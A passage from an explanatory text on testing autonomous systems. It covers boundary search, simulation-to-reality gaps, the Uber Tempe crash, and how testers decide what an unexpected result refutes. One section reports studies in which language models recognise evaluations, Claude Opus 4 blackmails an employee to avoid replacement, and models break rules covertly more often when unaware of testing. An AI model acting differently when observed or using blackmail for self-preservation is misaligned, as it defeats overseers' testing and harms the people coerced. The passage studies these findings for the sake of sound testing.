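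Mullins and colleagues compared their Gaussian process search with Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to spread runs evenly. For *n* runs, Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of every factor into *n* equal slices and uses each slice once. They reported in 2017 that their search did better on every measure, and that on the sharp-edged function it covered nearly all of the boundary in less than half as many runs.

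The dissertation used a different even spread, called a Sobol sequence, and counted the runs each method needed to cover 90% of the boundary.

| Function | Even spread | Gaussian process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates2d | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Plates3d | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

Mullins's nearest-neighbour search needed less than half as many runs as the even spread on both functions. Adding the third input removed most of the Gaussian process search's advantage. Every method needed far more runs for three inputs than for two, and even the best needed 24 times as many.

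### Sorting the results into boundaries

A tester has to extract the boundaries from a list of thousands of runs, and the 2017 article compares two ways to do this. The first keeps the steepest 10% of points on the surface and groups those that lie close together. The second uses mean-shift clustering, which groups similar scores without needing the number of groups in advance. It treats each group as a type of performance, then looks for neighbouring points of different types.

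Precision and recall measure how well each method works. Precision is the share of the points labelled as near a boundary that were near one. Recall is the share of the points near a boundary that the method found.

| Function | Steepest points: precision | Steepest points: recall | Mean-shift: precision | Mean-shift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2d | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Plates2d | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
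| Plates3d | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

On Plates2d, mean-shift produced no false positives and missed about one in eight of the points near a boundary. On Plates3d, it missed about 40% of such points, while the simpler method missed 11%. These figures, from Mullins and colleagues, only partly support their conclusion that mean-shift is the better method when results fall into distinct categories.

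These figures come from 5,000 evenly spread runs on each two-input function and 15,000 on Plates3d. The engineers chose an even spread so that a poor search could not spoil the test of the sorting. The figures therefore do not show how well the search and the sorting work together.

### An undersea vehicle with 18 factors

The engineers also applied the tool to a simulated unmanned undersea vehicle. In the simplest mission, the vehicle had to travel to a goal and then to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The testers varied the positions of three square obstacles, giving six factors. Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point. Moving one obstacle slightly could close a channel and change the outcome.

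A larger study had 18 factors, including the start time (which determined the tide), the time window and the positions of obstacles. The vehicle had to hold its position in three areas in a set order, surface in a fourth during the time window to transmit data, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return. The engineers had deliberately made the software's decisions imperfect so that all four outcomes would occur. The results therefore do not measure how often a real vehicle would fail.

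Mullins submitted a million evenly spread runs, of which 850,000 were valid, and a million chosen by the search, of which 883,000 were valid. Compared with the evenly spread set, the search devoted 20% fewer runs to the most common type of boundary and at least 50% more to each of the others. But its runs were only about 10% closer to a boundary on average.

The gain is small because 18 factors have so many possible combinations of settings. Testing every combination takes 262,144 runs with two settings per factor and 387 million with three. Even 883,000 runs therefore cover such a space very thinly, and a point's nearest neighbour may differ from it in many ways at once.

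One remedy is to find out which factors matter. Mullins's program fits a decision tree to the outcomes and measures how much each factor contributes. It then shrinks the scale of the unimportant factors, so that points differing only in those count as close. In a test on Plates3d with up to ten useless factors added, precision fell by about 90% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour search and by about 15% for the rescaled search. However, a factor that matters only in a small region will look unimportant in this analysis, and the program may neglect it.

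In one of the informative pairs, barriers blocked the vehicle's way, and the scenarios differed in how long the transmission window stayed open. With the longer window, the vehicle spent more fuel trying to get past the barriers and returned safely without finishing its mission. With the shorter window, it left earlier to transmit and had enough fuel to finish, but later got trapped and crossed the no-go area to get home. A tester might not have guessed that a communications deadline could determine whether the vehicle entered the no-go area.

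### When testers know the threshold

If a requirement sets a fixed limit, testers can search for the points where the score crosses it, whether or not anything jumps. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2005, in *Active Learning for Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*. Their "straddle" score is

1.96*σ*(*x*) − |*μ*(*x*) − *t*|

where *t* is the threshold and the other symbols have the same meaning as before, with *σ* as a standard deviation. A positive value means that the threshold lies inside the 95% interval for the score at that point, so the testers cannot yet tell which side the point is on.

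In the earlier example of a vehicle that brakes 20 m from an obstacle, the score was the final gap minus 1 m, so *t* is 0. The uncertainties below are invented.

| Speed | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 8.7 m | 2 m | −4.8 |
| 16 m/s | 0.7 m | 1 m | 1.3 |
| 16.2 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.05 m | −0.15 |

The rule selects 16 m/s. A speed of 16.2 m/s is closer to the limit, but the testers already know that the vehicle passes there. RAPT's rating would be a poor guide here because the gap shrinks smoothly with speed and there is no cliff at the limit. But the straddle rule would miss a cliff entirely on the safe side of the limit, such as a sudden change from stopping 30 m short to 10 m short.

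Testers can use the same rule to follow Porter and colleagues' advice by replacing the stopping gap with the model's prediction error and setting *t* to the 3 m tolerance. The rule then selects runs near where predictions change from acceptable to unacceptable.

### Pairs of nearly identical inputs

Other methods search directly for pairs of nearly identical inputs that produce different behaviour. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, rate each pair by the difference between its outputs divided by the difference between its inputs.

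This ratio also helps to tell a true jump from a steep slope. Suppose a vehicle starts braking at 30 m when travelling at 14 m/s and at 45 m when travelling at 15 m/s, a ratio of 15 m per m/s. If the testers then try 14.5 m/s and braking starts at 37.5 m, the ratio is still 15 and the behaviour is changing steeply but steadily. If braking starts at 45 m, the whole change happens between 14 and 14.5 m/s, and the ratio doubles to 30. At a jump, the ratio keeps doubling each time the testers halve the interval, until measurement error hides it.

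In *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) search for pairs of inputs where a system handles one correctly and fails on the other. They applied the method to a program that reads handwritten digits and one that keeps a simulated car in its lane. The search alters a description of the input, such as the curve of a road, so the altered roads are still recognisable as roads.

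A close pair is valuable because few differences could explain the change in behaviour. When many factors still differ, as in the 18-factor mission, testers can narrow them down by bisection. They start from one scenario of the pair and change half of the differing factors to the other scenario's values. The result determines which half to divide next. Five runs are enough to find one factor among 18 that switches the behaviour when it is changed, possibly only because some of the others have already been changed. Bisection works only if the same scenario gives the same result each time.

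### What hides a jump

Noise turns a sharp boundary into a band where either result may occur. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, gradually widened the boundaries of a test function to test the nearest-neighbour search under noise. The search still concentrated on the right regions when the bands were narrow, but became less precise as they widened. Eventually the bands overlapped almost everywhere and the search chose points no differently from an even spread, which is a reasonable way to fail when there are no distinct boundaries left to exploit.

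Occasional wrong results scattered throughout the test space do more harm. A single odd result among ordinary ones looks like a boundary, so the program runs more tests around it. In Mullins's tests, the search's performance dropped steeply as the share of such results rose from 0 to 10%, although it still did better than evenly spread tests. Repeating a surprising run before searching around it would avoid some of this waste.

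Narrow islands are harder to find. Suppose a vehicle misbehaves only when each of six factors lies within a particular tenth of its range. That region is a millionth of the test space, and 100,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of entering it. An adaptive search does no better until a run happens to land inside, because neighbouring results are all the same, which leaves both of RAPT's ratings close to zero. Testers can reserve some runs for an even spread, as Mullins did with 30,000 of 150,000 scenarios in a later study, but this helps only with islands large enough for those runs to hit.

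A Gaussian process can also smooth out a jump, because it assumes that nearby points have similar scores. It fits a slope instead, whose width depends on the spacing of the runs. Given only the braking runs at 30 and 60 m, the fitted surface would decline gradually between them and be steepest near 45 m, although the real change is at 55 m. The surface is useful for choosing the next run, but locating a jump requires tests on both sides of it.

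Finally, a jump in behaviour may not show up clearly in the score. Mullins ran 40,000 undersea scenarios ten times each, with random currents and simulated navigation errors. In one scenario, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position determined whether it continued its mission or turned back for lack of fuel, so its closest approach to the survey area also jumped. Yet the pass/fail score varied less there than in scenarios where the vehicle made the same decision every time and narrowly hit or missed its target. A search based on pass or fail would have prioritised those scenarios.

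This evidence supports Porter and colleagues' side of the dispute, and it comes from a programme built to find performance boundaries. In Mullins's later study, too, most of the pairs on one common boundary differed only in whether a slight deviation clipped a no-go area, and the software made the same decisions in both runs. His remedy was to keep detailed measurements, such as distances and fuel, and to look for boundaries in those as well. Searching on all of them at once spreads the runs too thinly, so he recommends a broad search first, then a focused one on the measurements that look interesting.

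### From simulation to the water

For test planning, the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends "automated outlier search and boundary testing" as an efficient way to cover large test spaces and to explore systems whose AI components nobody fully understands. Mullins's results support the efficiency claim more strongly for tests with two or three factors than for tests with 18. The results also include an attempt to reproduce a simulated boundary with a real vehicle.

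In November 2017, the engineers took an undersea vehicle about 1.5 m long to a Navy test range at Keyport, in Washington State. They had results from about 123,000 simulations with 13 factors, but time for only 24 runs in the water. They chose five pairs of scenarios, each pair straddling a different boundary where the vehicle's behaviour changed. Before the trial, they simulated 2,000 slight variations of each scenario. Most of the scenarios turned out to be much closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original data, and some lay next to boundaries that nobody had found.

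The actual currents had almost no relation to the tidal data in the simulation, and the vehicle's speed differed too. This shifted the boundaries.

| Pair | Change in behaviour | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collides with a no-go area near a waypoint, or avoids it | As predicted |
| 2 | Abandons a waypoint, or tries to reach it | Change confirmed, but the rest of the route differed |
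| 3 | Leaves early to transmit, or completes the survey first | Both runs on the same side until testers changed the time window |
| 4 | Resumes the mission after transmitting, or goes home | Both runs on the same side until testers reduced the battery charge |
| 5 | Transmits before surveying, with enough fuel to finish or not | As predicted, in a single run of each scenario |

Mullins regards the trial as a success because the vehicle showed every behaviour the engineers wanted to test. The result is more mixed for a decision model. The trial confirmed that the software makes these choices, but the simulation was wrong about when it makes them in two of the five cases. The engineers had seen from the variations that both cases were at risk, so they had prepared scenarios further from the boundary. Two scenarios that are very close together locate a change precisely in simulation, but a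 small simulator error can put both on the same side of the boundary in a live test.

Live tests near a performance boundary are also dangerous, since a small error can turn a near miss into a collision. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, a separate monitor that takes control if the system approaches an unsafe state, and suggests that this lets testers explore more boldly. It also warns that safety limits are hard to define in many dimensions at once. If the monitor takes over too early, the testers will not learn what the system would have done.

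### A discontinuity in time

So far, the testers have changed a condition between runs, but behaviour can also jump within a single run. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings in 2019.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Each time it changed her type, it discarded her earlier positions, and without them it often treated her as stationary.

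| Seconds before impact | Type assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
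| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but the software's representation of her jumped, and it didn't predict that she would be in front of the car until the last two seconds. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. At 44 mph, the car was about 110 m away when the software first detected her, and it could have stopped in about 28 m with the deceleration used in the braking example.

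The board found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of watching the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures had contributed. It also found that the software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

A search like RAPT's might have found the collision if the simulator had included such a pedestrian and reproduced the software's changing classification of her, but it would not have shown the cause. An outside observer would have seen the car keep a nearly constant speed, with no abrupt change until it was too late. To find a sudden jump in the predicted path, testers need a record of the software's perception output at each moment, so that they can compare the path just before and just after every change of classification, including in runs that ended safely. A tester who believed that the car predicted people's movements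 from their past positions could have refuted that model without a collision by finding one steadily moving person whom the software suddenly treated as stationary.

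## Deciding what an unexpected result refutes

At 20 m/s, the vehicle started to brake 55 m from the obstacle, although the time model predicts 40 m. Before the testers reject the model, they have to consider other explanations. Even if the model is true, the software may have misjudged the distance, the simulator may have put the obstacle in the wrong place, or someone may have entered the wrong speed.

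### Why a miss refutes only the whole

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on theories about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is false, but not which. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

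If a decision model *M* and assumptions *A*₁ to *Aₙ* together imply a result that does not occur, it follows only that *M* or at least one of the assumptions is false.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a driving test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software. These parts can serve as a checklist of assumptions. Scoring belongs on the checklist too, because an analysis of the CARLA Leaderboard, a driving benchmark, found that the benchmark counts many failures that the vehicle under test did not cause and misses some kinds of accident (cited by Li and colleagues).

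Sometimes an unexpected result refutes an assumption rather than the theory being tested. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and calculated where another one should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. In 1915, Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

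An unexpected result is stronger evidence against a model when the testers are more confident in their other assumptions, such as that their equipment works. Suppose they are 90% confident in the time model and, independently, 70% confident that all their assumptions hold. If the model and the assumptions are all true, the unexpected result cannot occur. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance. After the result, the probability of the model falls only to 73%, while that of the assumptions falls to 19%. If the testers had been 99% confident in the assumptions, the probability of the model would have fallen to 8%.

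### Four checks before blaming the model

Testers can make the cheaper checks first.

| Check | What it can rule out | What testers must log |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Chance variation | All conditions, software versions, random seeds and the time of each event |
| Compare what the system perceived with what was there | Errors in sensing and position | The system's estimates and the true values at each moment |
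| Replay the perceived input to the decision component alone | Faults in the brakes, the steering or the links to them | Every input to the component, its stored memory and its commands |
| Repeat in another simulator or live | Errors peculiar to one simulator | Everything needed to rebuild the scenario |

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with the obstacle 50 m ahead, and it brakes at once, although the time model predicted that it would not.

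Repeating a run with identical inputs can give a different result, even in a simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes in a simulated rover, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, and communication delays. Results from its other test system, which assigns lifts to passengers, varied because the software searches for a good assignment partly at random, although the simulator itself did not vary.

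If the unexpected result never recurs in ten repeats, it was probably a fluke. If it recurs in four, it still counts against the model, because a model that allows a 5% chance of a miss on each run would rarely miss that often. The testers should leave the original run out of this count, since they chose to repeat it because it was a miss. Repetition cannot expose an error that is the same in every run, such as one caused by a misaligned radar.

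The system's log can show whether a sensing fault explains an unexpected result. Suppose the log shows the software estimated the distance as 38 m. The time model predicts braking at that distance, so the vehicle followed the model and the fault lay in the sensing. If the log shows 50 m, the sensing was not at fault. Porter and colleagues recommend building the means to record such data into the system. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means measuring the system's internal decision process as well as its movements.

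The testers replay the logged input, 50 m and 20 m/s, through the decision component alone. If it commands braking, the unexpected braking came from the decision. If it does not, they should check what happens after the decision, where a separate emergency system, for example, may have applied the brakes. The replay has to include any information the component had stored from earlier moments. Uber's software predicted paths from past positions, so a single moment of input would not have reproduced its behaviour.

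Testers can also replace the system's perceived input with the true values. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small robot car that had separate modules for perception and planning. On a course with obstacles on and just after a bend, the car failed in four of eight live runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the car passed all eight live runs and all eight simulated ones, so they attributed the failures to perception. The sample is small, but if perception had made no difference, there would have been only about a 4% chance that all four live failures fell in the eight runs that used it.

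This exchange requires a boundary between modules. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has none, so testers can only change the images and see how the steering responds.

If the first three checks don't explain an unexpected result in a simulated test, the simulator is the remaining possible cause other than the decision model. A live run is the best check, but repeating the test in a second simulator is safer and usually cheaper. If the result recurs there, and the log supports the other assumptions, the testers have good reason to attribute it to a flaw in the decision model.

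### How often simulated failures recur

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often failures found in simulation recur in other simulators. They searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems left their lane, then reran a sample of the failures five times in simulators the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 47% of the failures from a search in one simulator were valid, compared with 70% from a search that ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which the simulators agreed.

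The comparison is biased toward the second method because failures from one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while failures from a pair had to recur only in the third. The choice of pair also mattered a great deal. For one pair, 99% of the failures were valid with one driving system and 25% with another. Even when simulators agree, they may share an error.

The study by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes the comparison with a real vehicle. It used two driving systems, the modular one described above and an end-to-end network that steers directly from camera images. In the mixed-reality runs, the researchers inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data of the physical car as it drove.

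| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures live |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

No failure occurred both in simulation and live. On an easier course, both systems passed every run in every setting. The simulator also got the car's movements wrong. With the same steering commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 45% smaller than the real car's. These results come from one small car on indoor tracks, so the percentages may not apply to road vehicles.

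The end-to-end network steered off the course when it received simulated images. This result counts against a decision model meant to cover such images, but not against one that covers only images from the real camera.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, found much better agreement between simulation and the physical robot for another small robot, a rover. They added patches of noise to the rover's camera images to make it leave its track, ran 60 noise patterns twice each in simulation, and compared the results with the physical rover's. Of 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) also occurred on the physical rover.

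That figure is less impressive given that the counts imply 43 of the 60 patterns made the physical rover fail, so a pattern picked at random would have "reproduced" 72% of the time. The simulated passes were much less reliable, since the physical rover left the track in 28 of 59 cases where the simulated one stayed on it. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of these failures.

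In a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two kinds of error false alarms and false confidence. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) consider missed failures more serious because a false alarm only wastes effort. Their program learns where a fast simulator and a detailed one are likely to disagree, and uses the detailed one there.

False confidence was also the more common error in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which compares simulated and real runs of a robot arm. The paired runs had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the control software. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the arm succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the arm touched it. For small drones, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four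 of six simulated faults recurred in the field. The other two involved the drone's emergency responses and the virtual fence that limits where it may fly.

A surprising result in simulation may therefore disappear, and simulated runs that produce no surprises are weaker evidence for the model than one would expect from their number.

### Whether the system behaves the same when tested

All four checks can pass and still mislead if the system behaves differently under test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test from cues such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and fully controlled emissions only during that test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions on the road, where one car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept confirming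 the wrong model of how the software controlled emissions.

Language models can pick up such cues without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one randomly chosen test and one randomly chosen real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better on records of software agents at work than on ordinary chats.

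A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, and may not act on its conclusion if it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence about whether such a conclusion affects behaviour. The researchers put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced, and told it to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. But because the runs are grouped by what the model stated, some other difference between them may have influenced both its statement and its action.

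Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering the written reasoning of OpenAI models. They found that awareness of being tested made the models covertly break rules less often, and lack of that awareness made them do so more often. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so testers need to take new measurements on the system they are testing.

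Testers can compare test-like requests with realistic ones, but the two usually differ in many ways. Suppose their decision model is that a language model refuses a certain kind of harmful request in any setting. To test this, they write 500 tidy requests with placeholder names, then make realistic versions with plausible names, typing errors and irrelevant attachments.

| Version of the request | Refused |
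|---|---|
| Test-like | 98% |
| Test-like, with typing errors added | 98% |
| Realistic | 91% |

The gap of seven percentage points is about five times its standard error, so the decision model is wrong. The middle row suggests that typing errors alone do not explain the gap. The names or attachments might still explain it for reasons unrelated to whether the request looks like a test, so the testers would have to vary those separately too.

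If the refusal rates had been equal, being tested might have had no effect on the system's refusals, or the system might have classified both versions as tests. The testers can ask a separate copy of the model to rate how much each version seems like a test. If the copy classifies most of the realistic versions as tests, the comparison had little chance of exposing a difference. Records of actual use, where privacy rules allow them, are a better standard of realism than anything testers write.

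### Revising the braking model without exceptions

Suppose the braking result survives every check, so the time model is wrong. A defender could still save the model by adding an exception, such as "the vehicle brakes 2 s before impact, except at 20 m/s, when it brakes at 55 m". This exception only restates the result. With enough exceptions like it, any model could fit any set of results without predicting new ones.

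The philosopher Karl Popper's rule was to accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. Le Verrier's proposed planet met this rule because astronomers could look for it at the position he predicted. Testers can apply the same rule to a suspected equipment fault. If they blame a misaligned radar, they should predict that it will misplace other objects by a similar angle, and then check. They may also limit the time model to speeds below 20 m/s, as long as they stop using it at higher speeds.

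A better revision changes the rule for all speeds. Perhaps the vehicle brakes when the obstacle is as close as the distance it expects to need for stopping. If it allows for a reaction time *t*, during which it keeps its speed, and then a steady deceleration *a*, that distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The two results give two equations:

20 = 10*t* + 100/(2*a*)

55 = 20*t* + 400/(2*a*)

Doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second leaves 15 = 200/(2*a*), so *a* is 6.67 m/s². Putting that into the first equation gives a reaction time of 1.25 s.

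Both values are plausible for a car, but fitting two adjustable numbers to two results doesn't show that the formula is right. Given the result of 20 m at 10 m/s, the formula could have fitted any distance from 40 to 80 m at 20 m/s. It gives 40 m with no allowance for braking, which makes it the old time model, and 80 m with no reaction time, which makes it the old deceleration model.

The revised model has to predict something that the testers did not use to build it. At 30 m/s, it predicts

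*d* = 30 × 1.25 + 30²/(2 × 6.67) = 37.5 + 67.5 = 105 m

The distance, time and deceleration models predicted 20, 60 and 180 m, so the result could easily refute the revision. The revision's prediction is three times the difference between the two earlier distances. An error of 1 m in either distance shifts the prediction by 3 m, so the testers need to measure both carefully. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 3 m. They decide before the run to accept any result from 99 to 111 m.

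### What it means to survive

The vehicle brakes at 102 m. The three old models' predictions were all far off, and the revised model passed the test. Philosophers disagree about what a model gains by passing such a test.

Popper called a model corroborated when a risky prediction drawn from it has been tested and has held. Corroboration describes how the model did in past tests. For Popper, it does not make the model more probable or guarantee anything about the next speed tested.

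In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and would probably not have fitted so well if the claim were false. How well a test probes for error depends on which error the testers have in mind.

A straight line and a power law, in which distance grows with speed to the power 1.46, also fit the first two results exactly. At 30 m/s, the straight line predicts 90 m and the power law predicts 99.4 m. If the straight line were true, the result would have fallen outside the accepted range 99.9% of the time, so the test was severe against that error. If the power law were true, that would have happened only about 45% of the time. The revised model passed, but the test did not rule out the power law.

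A Bayesian calculates how probable each formula is after the result. The likelihood ratio is about 1,800 to 1 for the revised model over the straight line, but 1.1 to 1 for the power law over the revised model. If the three formulas were equally probable beforehand, the revised model now has a probability of 47% and the power law 53%. But testers might think it unlikely that an engineer would choose a power of 1.46. If they initially give the revised model a probability of 90% and each of the others 5%, the revised model's probability rises to 94%.

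Mayo would not accept that starting opinion as a substitute for a test, since nobody has yet checked for the power law. A Bayesian would reply that it is reasonable to use what engineers know about brake design. Under all three accounts, another run at 10 m/s, where the formulas agree, would add no support, and a result of 60 m would count heavily against the revised model.

Popper and Mayo would give the revised model little credit for the 55 m result that prompted the revision, because the testers chose the model's two numbers to fit it. A Bayesian can give the model some credit. If the formula had given equal probability to every result from 40 to 80 m, it would have given a 5% chance to a result within a metre of 55 m, far more than the time model did. The testers must then judge how probable the formula was before they saw the result, which is hard to do honestly afterwards.

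The difference matters most when testers have tried many formulas. If they tried twenty and reported only the one that matched 102 m, Mayo would call the test weak, because one of the twenty would probably have matched by luck. The likelihood of 102 m under that formula is the same however many they tried, so a Bayesian has to account for the search in the starting probabilities. Testers can avoid the dispute by writing down the formula and its prediction before the run. They could next compare the revised model with the power law by simulating a run at 40 m/s, where the revised model predicts 170 m and the power law predicts 151 m.

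## Dividing a limited test budget

The testers refuted the time model and checked its replacement in a few well-chosen runs. They still do not know how often the vehicle will fail in use, or whether some untried condition makes it fail every time. Answering these questions requires different kinds of test, and all the tests share one budget.

### Matching tests to questions

| Question | Kind of test | What it yields | What it leaves open |
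|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail? | Typical conditions | A failure rate or an upper bound on it | Which decision model is right |
| Can it fail, and how? | Edge cases and failure search | Examples of failures | How often they would occur in use |
| Where does its behaviour change? | Bisection and boundary search | The positions of discontinuities | Why the behaviour changes there |
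| Which decision model is right? | Discriminating tests | A probability for each listed model | Whether an unlisted model is better |

Weng and colleagues point out that testers who have both a failure rate and a list of failures may still not know which starting conditions are likely to lead to failure. Their method maps the conditions from which a system stays safe almost everywhere. A boundary search gives a rougher version of this map.

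### A plan for 10,000 simulated and 20 live runs

Suppose the testers of the braking vehicle have a budget of 10,000 simulated runs and 20 live ones. The division below is a judgement, not the result of a formula, and is meant for a buyer who wants both a failure rate and a decision model.

| Order | Purpose | Simulated runs | Live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find obvious faults, noise and simulator errors | 500 | 4 |
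| 2 | Try edge cases and search for failures | 2,000 | 2 |
| 3 | Locate discontinuities | 1,500 | 4 |
| 4 | Separate rival decision models | 500 | 6 |
| 5 | Estimate the failure rate under typical conditions | 3,000 | 0 |
| | Held back for surprises | 2,500 | 4 |

**Stage 1.** The testers make 300 simulated runs under typical conditions, enough for a 95% chance of revealing a fault that causes a failure on 1 trip in 100. They use the other 200 to repeat 20 test points ten times each and measure the noise. They make the four live runs this early because a simulator that gets the vehicle's braking wrong would mislead them in every later stage.

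In stage 2, most of the 2,000 runs go to a search program, because a covering array needs only a few dozen. One or two long searches are better than many short ones, because a search may, like Moss's, need hundreds of runs before it does better than random sampling.

**Stage 3.** If braking changes somewhere between 30 and 60 m, locating the change to within 10 cm takes nine bisections, or 27 runs with three at each distance. The 1,500 runs are therefore enough for about 55 such searches, each at a different combination of speed, light and slope. For the live runs, the testers choose two pairs of test points and space the points in each pair further apart than the simulation suggests, in case the real change is somewhere else.

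Stage 4 gets few simulated runs because two or three good ones can separate a pair of known models. Five hundred runs are enough to compare 50 pairs, with ten runs for each. Many of the rival models will come from the failures and discontinuities found in earlier stages. Stage 4 gets the most live runs, however, because a single test that separates two models can change the testers' minds, whereas even 20 typical live runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

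**Stage 5** estimates the failure rate. These runs come last because a repair would restart the count. If all 3,000 runs pass, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Using the whole simulated budget this way would lower that bound only to about 1 in 3,300, and the testers would learn little about how the vehicle decides.

Investigating a surprising run takes 210 runs, 10 to repeat it and 200 to search around it, so the reserve is enough for about a dozen investigations. The testers can add any runs left over to stage 5. If they use none of the reserve, stage 5 will have 5,500 runs and the bound will be about 1 in 1,800. The calculation stays valid if they fix the number of runs before they see any results from stage 5.

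### When circumstances change the plan

If the manufacturer does not reveal how the software works, the testers have less basis for judging which rival models are plausible. They should first ask for access. Porter and colleagues advise buyers to obtain rights to the decision software and its data. If they are refused, the testers could move 1,000 runs from stage 5 to stages 3 and 4, but this would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 670. If no decision model survives stage 4, the buyer has little basis for using the vehicle in conditions unlike those tested.

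Simulation can replace live tests that are too dangerous to run, according to MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024). Testers can run the remaining live tests under gentler conditions, such as at 5 m/s instead of 15 m/s.

For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues propose a method modelled on the training of doctors. The owner first puts the least risky capability into service under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with its riskier ones. The system gets more freedom as it shows it can operate safely. For example, a person could drive the braking vehicle while its software logged when it would have braked. The log would be a good test of the first decision in each approach, but not of later ones, because the driver's actions would already have changed the situation.

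The software may also be updated midway through testing. Suppose the testers have completed 1,500 of the 3,000 runs in stage 5 and have not touched the reserve. The old runs do not establish the new version's failure rate, so the testers need another 1,500 runs from the reserve, which leaves 1,000. Comparing the versions at any earlier test point takes only new runs of the updated software, because the testers already have the old version's results. One run on each side of the 55 changes in braking takes 110 runs, or 330 if each run is done three times.

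If the system's decisions still change at the same points, the old decision model probably still applies there. The testers should also try some new points. Weng and colleagues warn that a fixed set of scenarios, repeated after every update, becomes "hackable", meaning that developers can make a system pass those scenarios without making it safer elsewhere.

### Putting edge cases into a failure rate

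To find out how much a rare condition matters, testers multiply the failure rate in that condition by its frequency in use. The overall failure rate is the sum over all conditions:

*P* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

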